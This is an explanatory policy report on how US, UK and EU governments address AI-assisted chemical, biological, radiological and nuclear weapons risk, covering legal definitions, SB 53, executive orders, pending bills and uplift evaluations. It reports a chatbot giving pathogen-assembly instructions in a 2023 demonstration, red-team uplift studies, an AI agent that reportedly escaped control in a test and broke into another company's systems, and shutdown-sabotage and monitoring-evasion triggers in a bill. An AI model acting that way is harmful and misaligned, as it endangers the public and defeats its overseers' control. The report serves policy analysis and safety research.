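# AI and weapons of mass destruction: why governments ask security agencies to reduce the risk of misuse

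## Weapons of mass destruction, catastrophic misuse and the agencies involved

Security agencies usually define weapons of mass destruction as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Building one has generally required trained people, materials that governments control and a lot of time. AI mainly affects the need for trained people, because general-purpose models can explain technical subjects, help plan experiments and work through problems that once required a specialist. Governments have therefore asked homeland security and other security agencies to reduce the risk that someone uses AI to obtain or use a CBRN weapon.

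In March 2024, Mary Ellen Callahan, head of the US government's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, told a House subcommittee that as AI advances, it will likely lower the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks for actors at every level of sophistication (*Securing our Nation from WMDs*, 2024). She cited no test or case to support this forecast, and in the same testimony she asked Congress to renew her office. Judging the forecast requires evidence and also clear definitions, because "weapon of mass destruction" and "catastrophic" each have several meanings in law and in official use.

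### CBRN weapons and the wider legal term

A chemical weapon kills or injures through the toxic effect of a substance. A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism, or a toxin that an organism produces. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from splitting or fusing atoms. The four differ greatly in how they are engineered and how many people they could kill, and they share the label "weapons of mass destruction" mostly because governments plan for them together.

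Officials at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) and "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" (CBRN) almost interchangeably. Callahan refers throughout to "WMD/CBRN" threats, and Rasicot (2022) writes in *Addressing Weapons of Mass Destruction and Health Security Threats to the Homeland* that the DHS Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office exists to protect against CBRN threats.

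American criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction much more broadly. Section 2332a of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it an offence to use such a weapon without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. Its definition covers weapons that harm through toxic chemicals, weapons involving a biological agent or toxin, weapons that release dangerous radiation, and any "destructive device", a term from the federal firearms statute. WikEM's *Weapon of mass destruction*, a page in a wiki for emergency doctors, lists the devices this term covers: bombs, grenades, mines, rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, and missiles with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive.

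The offence in section 2332a of title 18 has no minimum number of victims. Federal prosecutors could therefore charge Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using weapons of mass destruction after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which the bombs were pressure cookers packed with explosive. Between 1998 and 2004 the section covered hand grenades but not chemical weapons, which another part of title 18 covered.

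The statute that governs DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (the CWMD Office) uses a definition that falls between the criminal law's definition and the agencies' everyday usage. It borrows that definition from the law on foreign-intelligence surveillance, in title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*). The definition includes explosives, but only those on the scale of a mass casualty incident. Another definition in title 50, in a chapter on defence against such weapons, leaves out explosives.

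| Legal definition | Ordinary explosives | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code, title 18, section 2332a (the criminal offence) | Included, down to a single grenade | No minimum |
| U.S. Code, title 50, section 1801 (which the CWMD Office's statute adopts) | Included if the device is designed, intended or able to cause a mass casualty incident | A mass casualty incident, or a "significant number" of victims |
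| U.S. Code, title 50, section 2302 (defence against such weapons) | Not included | A "significant number" of victims |

Prosecutions under section 2332a can involve a pipe bomb, so their number doesn't show how often people have sought a CBRN weapon. The official concern about AI is with weapons of mass destruction in the narrow sense. Callahan describes a presidential order that directed DHS to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats.

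### Frontier models, open-weight models and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones appear. Legislators need a firmer definition, and California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first American statute on the safety of such models, bases its definition on the amount of computation used in training. In the text that AGORA, an archive of AI laws, publishes as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is easy to check but can soon become outdated, so the statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the definition. The legislature also acknowledged in its findings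 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may need separate legislation.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Safeguards are measures that stop a model or service from helping with harmful work. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and checking customers' identities. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply all of these and tighten them as soon as it finds a problem. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer see how people use their copies, and it cannot recall them. SB 53 has no separate category for open-weight models, though its definition of "deploy" includes making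 a model available for copying or modification.

### Catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to help cause mass casualties or comparable harm. The definition excludes accidents and misuse intended to cause harm on a smaller scale.

Catastrophic misuse is intentional, so the term excludes accidents. If a model gives a plant operator bad advice and a storage tank ruptures, the result may be a disaster, but nobody intended it. The term also excludes harm that an AI system causes without any human wanting it, such as when a model escapes its developer's control and attacks computer networks. Researchers usually call this loss of control, and it needs different remedies, because checking customers does not stop a model that causes harm without being told to. Finally, the term excludes ordinary crime, which is smaller in scale.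 Using a chatbot to write fraudulent letters or plan a single murder is misuse, but police forces deal with both under laws that long predate AI.

How many casualties make a "mass" is a matter of choice, and SB 53 is useful because its drafters had to choose. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

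- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level assistance in the creation or release of a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight
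- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Only the item on CBRN weapons describes the kind of help a malicious user would seek from a model. The other two deal with systems that act without supervision or escape it. The legislature makes the same distinction in its findings, between "malicious uses and malfunctions".

The figure of 50 has no special authority. It was more than 100 in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, and a later Assembly analysis gives the lower number. Fifty-one serious injuries with no deaths would meet the threshold, as would a pandemic that killed millions, so it sets a minimum and is a poor measure of how bad an event could get. The definitions also do not explain "expert-level" or "materially", so a developer, and eventually a court, will have to decide how good the assistance must be and how much of the harm it must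 account for.

SB 53 excludes three things from its definition of catastrophic risk: information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model), lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exception for public information matters most in practice. A model can discuss weapons at length without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, provided that the user could have found much the same information in a library or through a search engine.

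### Three hard cases

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a plan to bomb a railway station with ordinary explosives, follows it and kills 60 people. Under title 18, he has used a weapon of mass destruction. The CWMD Office's statutory definition probably covers the bomb too, because it killed so many people. The attack is also catastrophic misuse in the plain sense, since he meant to kill on a large scale and the AI system helped him. But he used no CBRN weapon, and the case also falls outside SB 53, because explosives are not among the weapons it lists and the statute requires an absence of human oversight, whereas the bomber directed the attack himself. If the bomb had killed two people, the charge under title 18 would be the same, but the scale would be that of ordinary crime. Cases like this are a real problem for police and AI companies, but they are not what governments mean when they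 ask for protection against AI-assisted CBRN attacks.

The missile is harder to classify. An engineer in a weapons programme uses a model to improve the guidance software of a missile that could carry a conventional, chemical, biological or nuclear warhead. The missile is a destructive device under title 18 if it has more than a tiny explosive charge. Whether it is also a CBRN weapon depends on the warhead, but the engineer's questions may be identical in every case. SB 53 covers help with the "release" of a CBRN weapon as well as its creation, so guidance work could qualify, but only if the programme intends to fit a CBRN warhead. The definition that the CWMD Office inherited leaves more room for argument because it covers a weapon that "has the capability" to cause mass harm by chemical, biological or radiological means. It is debatable whether an empty missile has that capability.

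Help with a missile should sensibly be judged by its purpose, so it is CBRN misuse if the user intends the missile to carry a CBRN warhead. But a company that sees only the conversation often cannot know the purpose. A government user will also say that it is building the missile to deter a war and has no plan to kill anyone. The plain definition of catastrophic misuse includes states, but it does not settle whether building a missile for deterrence counts as misuse.

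In the last case, a researcher uses an AI tool to design legitimate experiments on a pathogen, makes a mistake in the laboratory, and causes an outbreak that makes hundreds of people ill. This is an accident, regardless of how many people it harms or how much the AI system contributed. The researcher does not intend harm and there is no weapon, so neither section 2332a nor the weapons clause of SB 53 applies.

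For the agencies, though, the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. When patients arrive at hospitals, nobody may know for weeks whether the cause was an attack, an error or nature. The National Biosurveillance Integration Center, the DHS unit that compiles disease reports, covers all three, as both Callahan and Rasicot told Congress. Early detection and a fast medical response help whatever the cause. Measures to identify malicious customers would not have stopped this researcher, who meant no harm.

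### The agencies

Expertise on the weapons and expertise on the models sit largely in different organisations. Those with a part in the matter are as follows.

- The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for protecting the United States against terrorism and other threats at home, and its components include the border, transport-security and emergency-management agencies. Its research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, is planning large investments in biosurveillance, the monitoring of disease and biological threats, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*.
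- The CWMD Office, which brought together staff and functions from five parts of DHS, was the department's centre for CBRN expertise until its break-up in 2026. It supplied detection equipment, training and intelligence to federal and local responders, and it ran BioWatch, an air-monitoring system for biological attacks that DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* places in 32 major metropolitan areas.
- The Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories, chiefly Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Their scientists hold the classified knowledge that anyone would need to judge whether a model's answer on a nuclear subject is dangerous.
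- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates terrorism and crimes involving weapons of mass destruction. When a local detector finds suspicious radioactive material, the FBI and specialist teams from the Department of Energy take over the response.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.
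- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government's science and technology department, also tests frontier models, and it studies how well their safeguards hold up.

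## What governments have asked security agencies to do, and the argument behind it

The United States made its request formal in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order that told the Department of Homeland Security to study how people might misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. President Donald Trump has since revoked that order, his administration has given much of the work to other agencies, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would put parts of it into law. Officials have relied on much the same argument throughout, though they rarely spell it out.

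### The White House briefing of 2023

In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to the White House to brief officials on how AI could help people make dangerous viruses. He carried a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), a chatbot had supplied the recipe, and the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly.

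The contents of the box probably came from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, Esvelt asked ChatGPT in 2023 to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. ChatGPT gave him accurate instructions, including which raw materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. The two accounts differ on who questioned the chatbot, but they almost certainly describe the same box.

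The demonstration was vivid but weak evidence. It showed that a chatbot would discuss the subject in useful detail and that a scientist could obtain the ingredients. However, a trained biologist asked the questions and could tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody assembled the pieces, the stage at which an untrained person would most likely fail. The demonstration also did not compare the chatbot's answers with what Esvelt could have found through a search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbot had added.

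Casagrande had other evidence besides the box. He was executive chair of Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and told a Senate forum that December, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (Casagrande, 2023), that the firm had worked with developers of leading language models since February. This included controlled experiments and red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model. He therefore knew the systems better than most officials did, though his firm's business also depended on developers and governments taking the risk seriously.

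### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. How much the briefing influenced it is uncertain, but the order dealt with both of the points that the test tubes made. One part of section 4.4 concerned what the models could do, and another concerned the sale of synthetic nucleic acids, the made-to-order DNA and RNA that companies supply to laboratories. In the text that the Federal Register (2023) published, the Secretary of Homeland Security had to:

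- evaluate, within 180 days, how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, and how AI could help to counter those threats
- consult experts from the Department of Energy, AI companies, universities and independent testing organisations about what the models could do
- report to the President on which types of model might present CBRN risks, and recommend rules for their training, deployment, publication or use
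- develop a way to stress-test the checks that sellers of synthetic nucleic acids make on orders and customers, and report on the results each year.

These are duties to study, test and advise. Section 4.4 gave DHS no power to make a developer change or withhold a model. It also limited the evaluation of models to "the sole purpose of guarding against those threats". This restriction is sensible because measuring how well a model can help with a weapon may produce dangerous knowledge.

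The order covered all four classes of weapon, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Most of the supporting work also concerned biological risks. The Secretary of Defense had to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how AI could increase biosecurity risks, including those from models trained on biological data. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic nucleic acids, and agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require grantees to buy from suppliers that followed it. No comparable programme covered chemical precursors or radioactive sources, although governments already control many of these under older laws.

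The Commerce Department also had to consult on models whose weights are widely available and report on their risks and benefits. Before making their own data public, federal agencies had to check whether it could help someone develop a CBRN weapon or train an AI system that would help develop one.

Biden's executive order left the size of the risk partly open, directing DHS to evaluate "the potential for AI to be misused". But its passage on synthetic nucleic acids said that AI could "substantially" increase the risk of misuse, and the order required new screening measures without waiting for DHS's evaluation.

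It also called for a separate memorandum on AI and national security. The White House issued this as *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and addressed it to the directors of the FBI and the NSA, among others, so by then the request extended well beyond DHS.

### What DHS reported in 2024

The 180 days ran out on Saturday, April 27, 2024. The CWMD Office issued its report the following Monday, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. In its press release that day, the Department of Homeland Security (2024) directed readers who wanted the CBRN report to a fact sheet. The full document did not appear until June 24, after what FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* described as apparent suggestions from presidential advisers.

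The office's main finding was that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by improving attackers' ability to "conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Callahan's public remarks were more confident than this written finding. She said in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign actors", and she had told Congress much the same in March.

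The report also found that physical barriers remained significant, because an attacker still needed a laboratory, which a chatbot cannot supply. It added that cloud laboratories, which run experiments on automated equipment for remote customers, might weaken this barrier. Such services could allow someone to develop parts of a weapon without attracting notice, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024).

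The office also pointed to weaknesses that AI had not caused. It found limits in American biological and chemical security regulations and in their enforcement, and thought AI could make these more dangerous, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*. If so, part of the remedy would be to repair the older rules, which would be worth doing even if AI models proved less useful to an attacker than officials feared.

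The office also found that developers had set up their own evaluations and red-teaming but did them differently, so one company's assurance that its model was safe could mean something different from another's. This finding supports a role for government, since a public body could at least apply the same test to every developer, but it does not show that the body should be DHS.

The report also predicted that AI would help defenders head off attacks. Its recommendations included a way to report weaknesses to the government without fear of prosecution. The report was a judgement by officials who had consulted experts, and it did not establish by experiment how much help a model gives.

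### After the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The DHS report remained available, but the revocation ended the order's requirement for yearly stress tests of nucleic acid screening.

America's AI Action Plan, published six months later in July 2025, revived the CBRN request in a different form. It said that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of CBRN or explosive weapons. It gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for these risks, in partnership with the developers and with agencies with relevant expertise. It did not single out DHS for this task, so the coordinating role passed from a security department to the Commerce Department.

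In its biosecurity section, the Action Plan also recommended that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. A second recommendation was that the White House science office help suppliers share information about suspicious buyers. The first is close to what Biden had ordered, which suggests that the two administrations disagreed less about biological misuse than the revocation implied. However, the Plan is a statement of policy, and agencies needed further instructions or legislation to carry out much of it.

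*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, opens by quoting the Plan. It states that the cost and expertise needed for a bioweapon had been falling sharply "for nearly a century" and that AI would speed up the decline. This history makes the danger more plausible, but it also means that some of the danger would exist without AI. A government that wants to know what AI has added must separate that from the danger that would exist anyway.

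CAISI's testing grew through voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to unreleased models (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI and Anthropic had held such agreements since 2024. Also in May 2026, the White House drafted and then postponed an order to formalize government review of new models while keeping it voluntary.

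#### The order of June 2, 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It creates a category called the "covered frontier model", defined entirely by hacking ability. The NSA, the Treasury and DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process to measure AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models exceed the threshold. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

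The order does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its instructions to DHS go through CISA and are about defending computer systems. Its section on criminals directs the Attorney General to prioritise crimes that involve unauthorised access to computers, and does not include section 2332a, the offence of using a weapon of mass destruction.

The gap may be small for general-purpose models, since a model that is very good at hacking is often very good at science too, and government testers with access to it could examine both. The gap is much wider for biological design tools, the specialised models that predict or design molecules and sequences. Such a tool may have no cyber capability, in which case the NSA would have no grounds to designate it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order (No. 14409)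 as focused mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

In August the White House was working to strengthen defences against biological attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Staff cuts early in Trump's second term had depleted the government's expertise, and one former White House expert told the newspaper that officials had "kneecapped themselves". By August the administration had also broken up the CWMD Office.

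#### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force will consult groups ranging from AI companies and infrastructure providers to religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The force reportedly has part of a CBRN remit. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists biosecurity threats and risks to the water supply among its areas of focus, along with finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services. The article does not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the White House has released few details, so the remit could be wider. The force must coordinate with DHS, the Pentagon and other agencies and report to Trump within 120 days. Its charter reportedly also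 includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a law would give security agencies information they now receive only if a company chooses to share it.

The force can make recommendations. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it had no durable strategy backed by congressional authority. The history of Executive Order 14110 supports her objection, because one president created its duties by signing an order and his successor removed them the same way.

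### Bills before Congress

Legislation would last longer, and four bills would give agencies duties related to AI and weapons of mass destruction. Each is based on a different view of what the government lacks.

Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, thinks the United States lacks a regular account of what terrorists are doing. In February 2025 he introduced the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) in Congress. It would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to send Congress a yearly assessment of how foreign terrorist organisations or individuals had used generative AI, or tried to, during the previous calendar year. The assessment would cover propaganda, recruitment and attempts to improve their ability to develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. DHS would publish the unclassified part. This could be useful evidence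 because it would record attempts by real people, which tests of a model's abilities cannot reveal. However, the assessment would only look back at the previous year, and it might miss a group that was quietly succeeding.

The House passed the bill by voice vote on November 19, 2025. The debate in the Congressional Record is short, and everyone who spoke supported the bill. Pfluger and his colleagues described how ISIS and al-Qaida had used AI to produce propaganda. None of them mentioned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cited a case in which a terrorist had used AI to seek one. The Senate sent the bill to its homeland security committee on November 20, and LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) listed no later action as of September 2026. Three Republican senators introduced a companion bill on June 11, 2026, and it was in the same committee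 in September, according to LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act would give DHS much more power, but mainly to deal with AI systems that go out of control rather than people who misuse them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI announced that one of its agents had gone out of control in a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Lieu said the bill was needed to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

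The US AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the technical means to restrict or shut down their models, and would let DHS, acting through CISA, order them to do so. DHS could issue an order if, for example, a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, or gained access to its own weights. It could also act if unintended conduct by an AI system caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Those thresholds are far lower than the ones in California's SB 53.

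These are loss-of-control events, and a model that helps a terrorist on request has not escaped control. A government lawyer might still argue that the bill applies. According to the summary in NDTV's *AI 'Kill Switch' Bill Floated by US House Lawmakers*, the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend, and no developer intends to help a terrorist. Even on that reading, an order could not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

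Through the ATOMIC Act, Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, want the Department of Energy to have its national laboratories test the most advanced AI systems for nuclear risks, including whether a system can generate sensitive nuclear information and whether it behaves deceptively. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI development over the previous five years would have to provide access for these tests. The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually during a seven-year programme.

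Here the task suits the agency, because the laboratories have classified knowledge. The sponsors are less clear about the danger. Jacobs said no one wanted "another Three-Mile Island", but that was an accident at a nuclear power station in 1979, and testing whether a model reveals weapons information would do little to prevent a similar one.

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a general CBRN review. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, and again before deploying substantially modified versions. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, whose list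 does not include nuclear weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed agency didn't finish its review in time. Gottheimer argues that a government review is needed because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it.

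| Bill | Agency | Relevance to CBRN misuse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | DHS | Yearly assessment that covers terrorists' attempts to use AI for CBRN weapons | Passed the House on November 19, 2025; in Senate committee as of September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS, through CISA | Indirect, because its triggers concern loss of control | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 |
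| ATOMIC Act | Department of Energy | Nuclear risks only | Introduced in the House |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department for the rules, NSA for the reviews | Chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Introduced on November 10, 2026; in House committees |

None of the four is law, and each will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. Senators have also been negotiating a broader draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53 and its definition of catastrophic risk.

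### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The British government asks for work similar to CAISI's, but it states the CBRN purpose more openly. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, and its first example was the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. It told the institute to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and to set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute, which does the testing, is a research body rather than a regulator.

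The European Union places the main duty on developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its preamble lists CBRN risks among those that deserve attention, including the ways AI might lower barriers to entry for weapons development. The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, makes CBRN one of four risks that signatories must always assess.

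The European Commission's AI Office, which is not a security agency, supervises these duties. National police and intelligence services remain responsible for catching people who try to build a weapon, but the Act does not give them the job of examining AI models. The European example matters to the American debate because it shows that a government can accept that AI might help someone build a CBRN weapon and still conclude that its main request should go to the companies.

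### The argument in six premises

These requests rest on an argument that officials usually leave partly unstated. The full argument has six premises, which together support the conclusion that governments should ask security agencies to reduce the risk of AI-assisted CBRN attacks.

1. **AI gives real uplift.** A person with an AI system can get further towards a CBRN weapon than the same person could with the sources already available. Casagrande's test tubes were meant to make this point, although the demonstration included no such comparison.

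2. **The help removes a barrier that matters.** Better information is dangerous only if a lack of information is among the things that hold attackers back. If they fail mainly because they have no laboratory, materials or practical skill, a model could be very informative and change little. DHS's own finding about laboratory access makes this premise harder to establish.

3. **Some actors would use it.** There must be people, groups or states that want such a weapon, would turn to AI for help, and would persist long enough for the help to matter. Pfluger's bill would have DHS look for them every year.

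4. **The possible harm justifies action on uncertain evidence.** Governments do not need to prove that an attack is likely if it could kill enough people and the precautions are reasonable. Biden's order relied on this when it required new screening measures before DHS had finished its evaluation.

5. **Security agencies have what developers lack.** This might be classified knowledge of weapons, intelligence about hostile groups, or legal powers to investigate and arrest. Without this premise, the argument would support duties on developers, as in the European Union, and give no particular reason to involve DHS or the NSA.

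6. **Workable measures exist.** The agencies must be able to do something that lowers the risk, at a cost to research, privacy and commerce that the public can accept. A serious threat that they could not reduce would be a reason to prepare for the consequences, but it would not justify asking them to prevent the misuse.

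## What "uplift" means and how it is counted

The argument for government action begins with the premise that AI gives real uplift. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it, so a claim about uplift means little until somebody describes both situations.

A figure for uplift applies to one kind of person, one task, one model and one baseline, which is whatever the person has without the model. Suppose a bank clerk and a mechanic each ask a chatbot how to rebuild a gearbox. The clerk learns a great deal but probably still fails, because he has no workshop and has never held the tools. The mechanic could have worked from the manufacturer's manual, so the chatbot saves her an hour. It would save her much more if the manual were out of print. If the task were only to list the parts, the clerk might do nearly as well as the mechanic. A chatbot that could examine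 photographs of the gearbox would change all of these results.

Research on weapons has to settle the same four points. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of non-experts writing attack plans, one using a pre-release model and the other using only an ordinary search engine. For the chemical scenario, a "non-expert" had passed at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject but had not finished a degree in it. The nuclear scenario had no minimum coursework requirement. The results provide little evidence about professional chemists or about physically making a weapon.

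Gupta and colleagues also distinguished generative uplift, which is help with writing a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, which is help with improving an existing plan. In at least one of the four CBRN domains, the two moved in opposite directions.

Researchers must also decide how large a gain has to be to count as uplift. For both new and revised plans, Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant gain of at least one point on their eleven-point scale (a tenth of the scoring range). Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, give a 10% gain in accuracy as an example of an increase that evaluators could detect but might not consider significant. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but a similar result could count as uplift in one assessment and not in the other.

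### From a model's knowledge to an attack

People often use "uplift" for any of four claims:

- The model knows something, in the sense that it answers questions on the subject correctly.
- A person learns it from the model, well enough to understand the answer and notice mistakes.
- The person completes a task with the model's help.
- An attack becomes more likely.

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. A good examination score supports only the claim about the model's knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that a leading model has outscored virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but that this does not establish that anyone could complete an experiment. A reader who cannot tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one may also learn less from the model than its score suggests.

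Whether people can carry out what they learn from a model is just as uncertain. The model that Gupta and colleagues tested gave some expert-level instruction in all four CBRN domains, but it produced material uplift only in the radiological domain, before its developer strengthened the safeguards. Nobody carried out the plans, so even in that domain the experts who graded them were predicting whether they would work. Chan and colleagues report that, in trials so far, AI has helped more with computer tasks than with laboratory work.

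A person may complete a task without making an attack more likely, because they may not want to hurt anyone or may lack something else that an attack requires. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on, identifies the step from demonstrated capabilities to estimates of risk as the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons.

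### Novices, experts and four kinds of gain

Novice uplift lets untrained people do what trained people can do, while expert uplift lets trained people do more than they could before. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly provides novice or expert uplift.

Uplift can mean that a person becomes able to do a task that was beyond them (access), finishes sooner (speed), succeeds more often (reliability), or becomes able to cause greater harm than they could before (maximum severity). Novices have the most to gain in access. A rise in maximum severity probably depends more on experts, because someone who can barely follow a known method is unlikely to improve on it.

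Dividing users into novices and experts is also rather crude. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A specialist in a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in her knowledge, while a specialist in the relevant field would mostly gain speed, breadth and help when something goes wrong.

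States may gain the least in proportion, because they already have skilled staff, private data and well-equipped laboratories. But a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a government adds it to those resources. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report uplift separately for each group. An average over all users could hide a large gain for the few people able to act on it.

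### Why a public answer can still save time

Much of what someone planning an attack might ask a model is already in textbooks and journals. California's SB 53 excludes such material from its definition of catastrophic risk. But public information can still be hard to use. The facts may be scattered across specialist documents, some of them wrong or out of date, and a beginner may not know what to look for. A model can gather the facts, put them in order, explain them in the user's own language and answer follow-up questions. Bengio and colleagues accept that the information is already on the internet, but conclude that AI lets novices find and understand it faster than searching alone.

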